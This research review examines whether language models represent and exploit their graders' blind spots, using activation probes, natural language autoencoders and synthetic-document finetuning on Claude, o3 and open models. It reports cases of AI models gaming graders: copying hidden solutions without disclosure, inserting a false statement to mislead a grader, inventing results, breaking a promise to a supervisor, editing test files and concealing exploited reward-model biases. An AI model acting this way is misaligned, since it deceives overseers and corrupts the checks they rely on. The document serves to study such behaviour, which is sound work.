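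Models may also share the mistakes they would need to predict. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. A model that makes the same mistake as its rater can correctly predict the rater's approval without representing the rater's blind spot.

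Judges' errors have patterns that a model could learn. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that roughly 60–65% of the errors made by the three best judges were approvals of wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people had the most trouble noticing omitted steps. A direct study could give a model records like these with the verdicts hidden and ask it to predict them.

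### Scoring an acceptance estimate

Such a study needs a way to score the predictions. The usual choice for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score. If p is the model's estimate of the chance of approval, and v is 1 when the evaluator approves and 0 when it rejects, then

Brier score = average of (p − v)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. If the evaluator's real chance of approving an answer is a and the forecast is p, the expected score is a(1 − a) + (p − a)², which is lowest when p equals a. The first term comes from the evaluator's inconsistency. If a rater approves a given answer 80% of the time, even the best possible forecaster has an expected score of 0.16 on it, so experimenters should collect several verdicts on each answer to estimate how low a score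 could go.

Suppose a model forecasts how the hurried rater and the tax specialist will judge the same five answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Forecast for the hurried rater | Hurried rater's verdict | Forecast for the specialist | Specialist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | Approves | 0.9 | Approves |
| Correct but clumsy | 0.4 | Rejects | 0.8 | Approves |
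| Wrong, with an invented citation | 0.8 | Approves | 0.2 | Rejects |
| Wrong, with a step left out | 0.7 | Approves | 0.4 | Rejects |
| Wrong, with an obvious slip | 0.2 | Rejects | 0.1 | Rejects |

This model predicts both judges well. For the hurried rater, its squared errors are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.068. For the specialist, they average 0.052.

Suppose a model makes the mistake seen in KaBLE and reports how likely each answer is to be correct, whoever is judging. If it gives the figures in the specialist's column for both judges, it still scores 0.052 for the specialist, because the specialist approves exactly the correct answers. For the hurried rater it scores 0.332, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by guessing. Its average over both judges is 0.192, which looks respectable even though its figures take no account of the hurried rater.

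The difference doesn't show in answers on which the judges agree. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, met a similar problem when testing whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. Across all questions, probes on another model's activations usually predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes on its own, largely because the models tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. When the researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had a modest advantage on factual questions but none in mathematics.

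The same restriction works for evaluators. In the table, the two judges disagree about the three middle answers. If a model forecasts the same probability p for both judges on one of these answers, its average score on that answer is ((1 − p)² + p²) ÷ 2, which is never below 0.25. On these three answers, the model that reports only correctness scores 0.313, and the model that tracks both judges scores 0.088.

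A model could still beat 0.25 just by knowing that the specialist is stricter. The hurried rater approves two of the three disputed answers and the specialist approves one, so a model that always forecast 2/3 for the hurried rater and 1/3 for the specialist would score 0.222. If the specialist had also rejected the clumsy answer and the hurried rater had approved it, always forecasting 1 for the hurried rater and 0 for the specialist would have scored a perfect 0. A fair test therefore needs plenty of answers like the clumsy one, which the stricter rater approves and the more lenient rater rejects.

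## What activations show about grader awareness

Without scores like these, the best evidence of what models represent about graders comes from their activations. Researchers have looked there for signs that a model has recognized a test or that it represents a grader at all, both of which are simpler than a forecast.

### Telling tests from real use

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They built linear probes from pairs of contrasting texts. The two texts in one pair contain the same question, whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and differ only in the answer, yes or no. They trained a probe for every layer on each of six sets of texts, which gave them 480 probes.

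They scored these probes on prompts already labeled as testing or deployment. The probe they chose for further work had an AUROC of 81.6, compared with 51.7 for a random direction, 58.4 for prompt length and 59.8 for a count of special characters. They picked the best layer using the same prompts, so 81.6 is probably slightly too high, but prompt length and special characters clearly don't explain it.

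The probe seems to respond largely to the style and subject of the text. It mistakenly gave test-like readings for real users' math questions when they resembled benchmark problems. Scripted conversations in which an AI behaved deceptively also tended to get more test-like readings than those in which it was honest. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four collections of deception tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each collection as tests. The collection at 37% consisted of short descriptions that resembled real situations. Test designers can still use such a probe to find prompts that look artificial.

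A probe for evaluation awareness can't reveal much about what an evaluator can catch. Suppose a benchmark's owners replace an exact answer check with a lenient AI judge and leave the prompts alone. The model's input is unchanged, so its activations while reading are too, and no probe could detect the switch. A model can learn what an evaluator can catch only from something in the prompt or from an association, formed in training, between certain kinds of prompts and certain kinds of graders. Probes for evaluation awareness aren't designed to measure either of these sources.

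The signal also seems to predate any grading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to separate real chats from three benchmarks in six open models, with an AUROC above 70 in each. The study also examines Olmo 3 at four stages of training and finds the separation already present in the base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The signal probably comes from the model having read a lot of text that looks like benchmarks, since it can't have started as knowledge of the graders used in that later training.

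The directions somewhat influence what models write. In the same study, at least 93.9% of responses stated no evaluation awareness, and probe readings hardly correlated with what the models stated. Still, adding the probe direction raised stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Steering worked much less well for Nguyen and colleagues. They instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, then measured how much of the lost 43 points they could restore. Steering with the probes restored less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt restored 83%. They also steered with individual features, directions that another method had extracted from the model and labeled. The best feature restored 25%, but one labeled as Japanese emoticons restored almost 22%, so even a moderate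 recovery is weak evidence that a feature is related to tests.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to mostly distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A linear probe measures only the concept that its builder chose. Anthropic's main tool for studying grader awareness, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the copy of the model that describes activations the verbalizer and the copy that rebuilds them the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short passages, from which the reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ. The usual measure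 of success is

share of variation explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation is lost on the way through the text. A detail as specific as one grader's weakness could easily be in the part that is lost.

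The tool's verbalizer is a complete language model, and it also sometimes invents details. Given a text about Korean history, it named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. However, they could check only claims about the text that the model was reading. A description that attributes a belief to the model has no comparable text to be checked against.

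Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. This is a particular problem for grader awareness. An activation might encode only that the model is working on a coding task in a familiar format, and a capable verbalizer could infer from this that there is a grader.

The researchers tested the autoencoder, which describes activations in words, on evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 because they could change how likely the model was to suspect a test. They ran it on the activations from 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model toward evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it away, and generally fell when they rewrote test prompts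 to look more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations on the company's website.

These results show that the measure tracks something related to testing, but some of what it counts is only recognition of a format. For example, one description that qualified as awareness was "consistent with swebench task format". The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the subject of a conversation can be enough to trigger a flag.

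Sampling also causes underestimates. In one test, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder found less awareness than the model openly stated, because the statements took up a small part of a long response and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed them. If 1% of the tokens in a response carry a signal, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

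### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic adapted this procedure to study graders in Claude Mythos 5's coding environments, the sets of tasks and scoring methods that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. It divided the environments by whether the risk of a model exploiting an AI judge was high or low. The study used a version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the released model.

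The researchers again sampled 50 tokens from each episode, now looking for descriptions that referred to a grader. A Claude model then reviewed any they found, along with the nearby text and a summary of the episode and its environment. It judged whether the episode showed awareness of a grader that the model had not put into words, and whether that awareness was nominal or exploitative (concerned with how the grader would interpret the model's actions).

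Both kinds of grader awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. The model almost never mentioned either kind in its written output. Anthropic's discussion compares the environments but gives no percentages, which would have been hard to interpret for the same reasons as its 5% figure for Opus 4.8.

We should see this pattern if models represent graders where doing so raises their score. However, the second step of the procedure could have exaggerated it, because the reviewing model had a summary of the environment. If the summary mentioned an AI judge, the reviewer may have been quicker to label an ambiguous description exploitative. Repeating the review with the summaries removed or swapped would show how much they mattered.

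Because autoencoder outputs can include made-up details, Anthropic checked the results with linear probes. Each probe was the difference in activations between the plain sentence "The Assistant is writing code:" and a longer version of it.

| What the longer sentence adds | What this introduces |
|---|---|
| A training episode | The setting, but no grader |
| A training episode and grading on correctness | A grader and what it rewards |
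| A training episode and grading on style | A grader and what it rewards |
| A training episode and grading on style by an AI judge | The same, plus the type of grader |
| A training episode and a style that exploits an AI judge | The idea that the judge has a weakness |

The researchers took the same 50 activations from each episode and subtracted the average activation h̄. They then measured how closely the result pointed in the direction v of each probe:

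similarity = (h − h̄)·v ÷ (‖h − h̄‖ × ‖v‖)

The linear probe's readings were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they were higher for episodes where the autoencoder had found grader awareness. A linear probe doesn't generate text that could include an invented account of a grader, so this agreement is good evidence that the autoencoder was detecting something in the activations.

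This doesn't show how much detail the model represents about its grader. All five longer sentences mention training, and three mention style, so an activation could match them without containing much about a grader. The last sentence comes closest to describing a blind spot, but it doesn't specify one. The same probe would have to cover both a judge that is fooled by a confident tone and a judge that never opens the code. To look for a representation of what the evaluator can check, researchers could contrast a judge that reads only the model's summary with one that also runs the code, then see whether the readings differ between environments whose actual judges differ in this way.

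Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned set, but couldn't measure grader awareness with them. The set may have contained no suitable features, or it may have contained some that Anthropic's way of interpreting features missed. Anthropic suspects that the cause in either case is that grader awareness combines several simpler concepts.

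Comparing snapshots from different points in training, Anthropic found that both nominal and exploitative awareness increased, mainly in the high-risk environments. Nominal awareness, the bare representation that a grader exists, increased more. A separate monitor checked the chain of thought for references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain. The rate at which it flagged episodes also rose, though it flagged far fewer than the autoencoder did. Training itself probably encouraged the increase in awareness, since it occurred mainly where judges were easiest to exploit.

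### Suppressing grader awareness

To test whether grader awareness affects behavior, Anthropic built three steering directions from similar sentences and suppressed each one while the model worked on tasks from the high-risk environments. It kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely dropped, which avoids one of the main problems with its steering of Opus 4.8.

The researchers counted three habits that they believed the graders encouraged. The model often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, praised its own conduct, and announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering made all three less common in the text it wrote for users. The reward for its behavior also fell, and fell most with the most specific of the three directions. There is no obvious reason a general disturbance would depend on how precisely the direction describes exploiting a judge, so this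 difference counts against the idea that steering simply disturbed the model.

This steering result is some of the best evidence that a representation of a grader affects what a model does. It supports the claim that the model represents what its graders reward. Whether it also supports a claim about blind spots depends on how steering affected the quality of the work. Anthropic reported that steering mainly changed the presentation of the solutions, not their content or approach, but didn't measure this.

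If the solutions were equally good, the proxy reward R fell while a gold reward R* for the code would have stayed about the same, so the judges would have been rewarding presentation. But judges in these environments are supposed to score behavior, including communication, so part of the lost reward may have been for something Anthropic wanted. Anthropic calls the three habits "not even obviously desirable", which suggests that part of it was not. Someone would have to score both sets of solutions with a better check to find out. Even if the judges were wrong to reward these habits, the model could have represented only that judges reward them, not that rewarding them was a mistake.

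Anthropic had two concerns about grader awareness. The first was that good behavior learned in training might depend on the presence of a grader and not carry over to real use. The steering results give some support to this, but only for superficial habits. The second concern was that the model might acquire a general tendency to exploit whatever defines success. Suppressing grader awareness caused no severe increase in misaligned behavior, but this doesn't directly address the second concern. Anthropic suggests steering the model toward grader awareness instead and checking whether it exploits more tasks.

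### From training to real use

The autoencoder detected little grader awareness in transcripts of Anthropic's everyday use of the model. The model was evidently responding to something about the training environments rather than treating all coding work as graded.

Anthropic then made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's messages and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward dropped, much as they had under steering, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly.

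If the habits depended entirely on grader awareness, a large change in them should have come with a large change in awareness. The result suggests that other features of the training prompts also trigger the habits directly. This fits the view that models learn to behave differently in different contexts without using any representation of a grader.

The measurement could be partly responsible, though. An episode counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions qualifies and the reviewer agrees, so the signal could weaken substantially in most episodes without changing the share of episodes counted as aware. The linear probes give a continuous reading, so they would be better suited to detecting such a change. Anthropic concludes that grader awareness is one of several causes of the difference between training and deployment.

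### Signals closer to a blind spot

A few cases come closer to showing that a model represents what a grader would wrongly approve. In one, Mythos 5 was working on a coding task whose finished solution was still in the project's version history. The task didn't prohibit looking at it. The model recognized that the task would be graded, copied from the solution, and presented the result to the user without mentioning where it came from. When the model justified a choice, the autoencoder's description was "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". This description concerns how the work will look to a reader, which is part of an acceptance estimate, but it doesn't identify an error that the grader would overlook.

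Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview in which the task prohibited macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead it. If the descriptions are right, the model guessed that the grader had a blind spot and would believe the line without checking the code. Researchers could test this guess by scoring the same script with and without the false line. A single transcript can't establish how often a model reasons like this.

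Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more controlled version of an experiment that earlier work had used to study o3, in which the model is asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones. With the reward rule in its prompt, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of the rule and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random vector.

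The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer. The experiment shows that the representation matters, but the prompt stated the rule outright, and the rule concerned only what the grader rewards. The behavior also varied with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

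Researchers deliberately created the clearest case of a model that knows its evaluator's blind spots. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an AI auditor various tools and asked it to find the cause of the model's odd behavior. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew these were biases in reward models.

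Auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders produced features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that reward models have biases. This resembles Anthropic's difficulty with grader awareness in Mythos 5, and suggests that a tool can detect the habits that exploit an evaluator but miss the knowledge that connects them.

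A weakness of the experiment for reading blind spots is that the verbalizer had also learned about the biases, because the researchers built the autoencoder from copies of the trained model. When given an activation about chocolate, the verbalizer might have described a bias that the activation did not encode. Running the same autoencoder on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show whether the biases came from the activations or the verbalizer, and the researchers have seen autoencoders transfer well between versions of a model. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while explanations from those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

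### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model reasoned in writing about a grader or reward that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Another Claude model read complete training transcripts to look for such reasoning. At the start of reinforcement learning, it found some in most of the long agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through many steps with tools. The rate then stayed fairly constant.

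Most grader awareness was stated in the newer study, whereas almost all of it went unstated in the Mythos 5 study. A change in method could explain much of the difference. The monitor for Mythos 5 looked for references to instructions that didn't exist, while the newer one counted any reasoning about how something would score the work, including automatic tests. The figures therefore don't show that models have become more likely to state their awareness.

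The finding that the rate of grader awareness stayed constant depends on correcting for episode length. Awareness was much more common in long episodes, and episode lengths changed during training. Suppose that 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones show awareness throughout training. If the share of long episodes grows from 30% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 32% to 48%. Anthropic avoided this problem by tracking long and short episodes separately.

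Its account of Mythos 5 describes no such correction, so longer episodes may explain part of the rise that the chain-of-thought monitor found there. Longer episodes are less likely to explain the rise in the autoencoder's figures, because the autoencoder processed 50 tokens from each episode regardless of its length.

Mythos 5.1 already had a high rate at the start, so most of this tendency came from earlier stages of training, though the later stage could still have changed what the model believed about graders. Claude Opus 5 wrote about graders at a similar rate on the same tasks. These tasks came from 16 coding environments that Anthropic had chosen because grader awareness was common in them. In environments that train honesty, harmlessness and other aspects of alignment, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying there because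 it could undermine oversight.

Anthropic also had a Claude model examine transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, using activations from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged most of these transcripts as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate a typical rate of grader awareness. In one, the model supported a lonely user over many simulated months, declined to make major decisions for them, and encouraged them to see a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the autoencoder described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". The model showed nominal awareness while behaving well, and the description may have been accurate, since the conversation came from an automated test.

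Another transcript provides evidence about the correctness estimate. The model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a game and told the user that one won decisively in its runs, although the model had no way to run code. According to the autoencoder's descriptions at those words, the model had never run the experiment and was inventing the result. If the descriptions are right, the model represented that its claim was false while making it. One description also called the invented result plausible, which hints at how a reader would receive it, but that description contains nothing about what this user could check.

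Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in its next model, Mythos 5.2, which it announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts. The rate was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. The figure would rise whether a model behaved better or worse when it suspected a test.

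*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work, which took only a couple of days, as very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a real benchmark task with a flawed scoring method, and it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Its response to obvious tests had changed far more than its treatment of weak graders, so measuring how it responds to obvious tests would be a poor guide to how it treats weak graders.

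## Whether behavior follows beliefs about the grader

To learn whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader, an experimenter has to change a belief while keeping the task the same. Anthropic's steering of Mythos 5 made some habits less common, but it suppressed a broad representation rather than replacing one specific belief with another. Højmark and colleagues instead gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, and they measure reward-seeking by the difference in the copies' behavior.

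### Why stating the belief in the prompt fails

An easy way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. The researchers told the model, in a note added to short Python exercises, that the grader rewarded one coding style and that another party, either users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the styles and measured how much the model's code changed. As a check, they told o3 checkpoints to please one named party above all others, and the measurement correctly identified that party.

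Without that instruction, an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training both shifted toward the grader's style, but the test couldn't establish which shifted more. When the note was in the system or developer part of the prompt, the early checkpoint shifted more. When it was in the user's message, the late checkpoint shifted more in the contest between grader and user (69 percentage points versus 56), and the two shifted almost equally in the contest between grader and leadership. Five other prompt-based tests also gave mixed results, with the early checkpoint scoring higher on two, the late one on two, and a tie on the last.

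GPT-5.5's results show how fragile such a test can be. With the note in the user's message, the model's code shifted toward the grader by 19 points in one contest and 40 in the other. When the researchers added a short label suggesting that the task had a hidden purpose, the code shifted slightly away from the grader in both. One transcript raises the possibility that the grader's stated preference was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

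A model that suspects a trap may choose the user's style because it thinks the real evaluator rewards loyalty to users. The test would then record a strongly reward-seeking model as loyal.

Explicit cases like this were rare in o3. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to its long, unfocused reasoning about what the test might be for, which makes the final choice hard to trace to any one belief. The late checkpoint also follows instructions less well in general, which would make its shifts smaller whatever its motives. Another possible explanation is that reward-seeking didn't increase between the two checkpoints. The researchers consider this less likely but acknowledge that the prompt-based results do little to rule it out.

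### Instilling a belief through documents

Synthetic document finetuning puts the belief in training data instead of the prompt. For each claim the tested model was meant to believe, another model wrote about 4,600 documents that treat it as true. One was a screencast script in which graders take list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) as a sign of expertise. Another was a transcript of a company meeting about OpenAI's commitment to double quotation marks. The tested model learns to predict this text, much as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining. It then gets a coding task that doesn't mention anyone's preferences, so the prompt contains no stated conflict that could look like a test.

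The claims concerned three choices of style that don't affect whether code works: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors quietly or stops at once. The documents described what the grader and others reward, but never how AI models respond. If they had described models writing comprehensions for graders, a model might imitate that behavior. An earlier experiment by Anthropic also used two opposed sets of documents, but one set described a Claude driven to maximize reward and prone to hacking. A change in behavior there could come from imitating the character, so it is weaker evidence about beliefs.

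Earlier tests of the technique found that planted beliefs often survive direct challenge, but those that contradict basic facts about the world are brittle. The researchers searched roughly 80,000 of their own transcripts for signs that models doubted the planted claims. They found only one case, in which a model considered that the information about grading might be "a red herring". The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down.

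### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from documents that graders reward comprehensions, and it begins to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users also want comprehensions and be trying to please the users. Højmark and colleagues point out that the documents could also simply have made comprehensions more prominent.

In a preliminary experiment, a model did make the inference about other people's wishes. The model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. It reasoned that leadership must want to comply with European law, and changed its code accordingly. Models trained to please different parties all changed by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

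The solution was to teach each copy two conflicting preferences. One copy learns that the grader rewards a feature f and the developer prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f and the developer prefers the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite and the developer prefers f)

For example, suppose each copy solves 300 exercises. The copy that believes the grader rewards comprehensions uses them in 240 solutions, and the other copy uses them in 90. The gap is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the developer, and near zero for a model that ignored both the grader and the developer, however often it used comprehensions.

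Percentage points become misleading when a model almost always or almost never uses a feature, because the rate has little room to move. The researchers therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, then

log-odds gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

In the example, this is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 2.2, so the odds of a comprehension are about nine times higher in the first copy. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the first is 0.36 in log-odds and the second is 2.4. To keep the result finite when a rate is 0% or 100%, the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

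### Testing the measure on models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues built three models whose intended target of approval was known, because nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please. They put OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in situations where pleasing the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership required different behavior, and instructed it to side with one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own goal, and trained a copy of the model on the edited runs.

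On short Python tasks, the gaps for all three models favored the right party. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor over users. On three other coding tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already favored the grader. Training moved it toward users on all four tests, but not always far enough to favor them. This is a reasonable defense of using the gap to measure change, but it also means that a single small gap is weak evidence of whom a model serves.

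The researchers also asked the trained models which style each party preferred. The model built to please leadership was almost always right about leadership, but right about European law only 27% of the time. When it trained on the European documents alone, its accuracy rose to 100%, so it could learn the fact. In 18% of the answers examined more closely, it recalled both preferences correctly but gave leadership's after reasoning about what leadership would want. So a model that gives a wrong answer about a grader may have the right knowledge but be trying to please someone else.

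Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent test. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. The researchers compared each model with its unmodified original, using the average gap on comprehensions between the grader and each of the three alternatives (users, leadership and European law).

| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
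| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

This result is hard to explain if the models had learned only a habit of editing test files, since that habit would not make a model more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops. Redwood had also formed the impression that the gpt-oss model became more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model, which fits the sizes of the two increases. But the original models had not gone through the same extra reinforcement learning, so some of the increase might come from training on any graded code, whether or not a model can cheat on it. Training a third copy of each model for as long on tests it could not edit would show how much of the increase comes from this.

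### The trend during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of parties, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average across the evaluations, the grader's gap against users, leadership and European law grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to every party in its documents.

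The trend was clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of real programming exercises. On coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was 17%.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the planted claims more often in their reasoning. On ten of the evaluations, the rate among the longest responses rose from about 1% to 11%. More frequent recall of the documents could make the late checkpoint follow the grader more often, even if it put no more weight on reward. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the claims correctly, and the average gap still grew. This check is weak because, on those ten evaluations, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

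It also leaves another explanation open. When o3 recalled anything from the documents, it nearly always recalled the grader's preference and hardly ever the rival's. The larger gap may therefore mean that o3 recalls the grader more easily, not that it weighs the grader against users and chooses the grader. Either behavior would count as reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, but forgetting what users want is a different fault from knowingly overriding it.

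### Honesty that depends on the grader

A further experiment planted beliefs about honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these priorities. The test, Broken Promises Coding, gives the model a task that it can complete only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model must promise a supervisor never to use it.

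| o3 checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that graders reward completion barely changed its behavior, while the opposite belief made it keep its promise. One would expect this if it had already assumed that graders reward completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

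The same pattern appeared in the Log Falsification scenario. In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint cited leadership's rule against deception. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it gave up, and it broke the promise, putting the grader's tests ahead of leadership's rule. The researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often o3 reasoned this way.

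This is strong evidence that o3's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, at least in two scenarios that closely resemble those in the documents. It is weaker evidence about blind spots, because a grader that rewards completion above all else would approve the broken promise even if it saw everything. o3 therefore didn't need to estimate what the grader would miss.

### Objections and a failed replication

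Højmark and colleagues adjusted the method many times before it worked reliably, so a gap near zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents were badly designed. Most of the tasks were short, and models recalled the planted beliefs less reliably in more complex settings. The list of parties was also incomplete. For example, a model might care more about OpenAI's published rules for its behavior than about any party in the experiment.

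The training might also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't check for this across a wide range of unrelated prompts. Differences between the documents for different parties could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, since every checkpoint was given the same documents.

The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This doesn't contradict the o3 results, but it counts against the idea that such training generally makes models reward-seeking. A null result is ambiguous with this method, since badly designed documents could also produce one. That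 explanation would be less likely if the method found a large gap in a version of Olmo trained to please its grader.

In the published discussion of the study, a reader asked whether the method works only because developers haven't yet trained models to distrust such documents. One of the researchers agreed that this helps, thought developers could probably train even current models to notice planted falsehoods, and expected the method to become less reliable as models improve.

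Another reader pointed out that the study looks only at behavior, and suggested searching the model's activations for the features that make it follow the grader. The same reader expected safety training to shift a model toward following its developer, but noted that gpt-oss-120b still tended to follow the grader after safety training.

### A model taught its evaluator's flaws

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure in which a model first reads invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, then learns to exploit most of them and hide that it does so. This procedure is behind models like the biased Claude Haiku 3.5 that an AI auditor examined with natural language autoencoders.

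Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After training the model on the documents, they sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and scored each answer by the number of flaws it exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest.

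As in the original study, the researchers held out five of the flaws by removing every training example that involved them. The final model still exploited these five more often than it had after reading the documents alone. A collection of separate habits can't easily explain this increase, because training had never rewarded exploiting those five flaws. The model must have combined a general tendency to exploit flaws with what it had read about each one.

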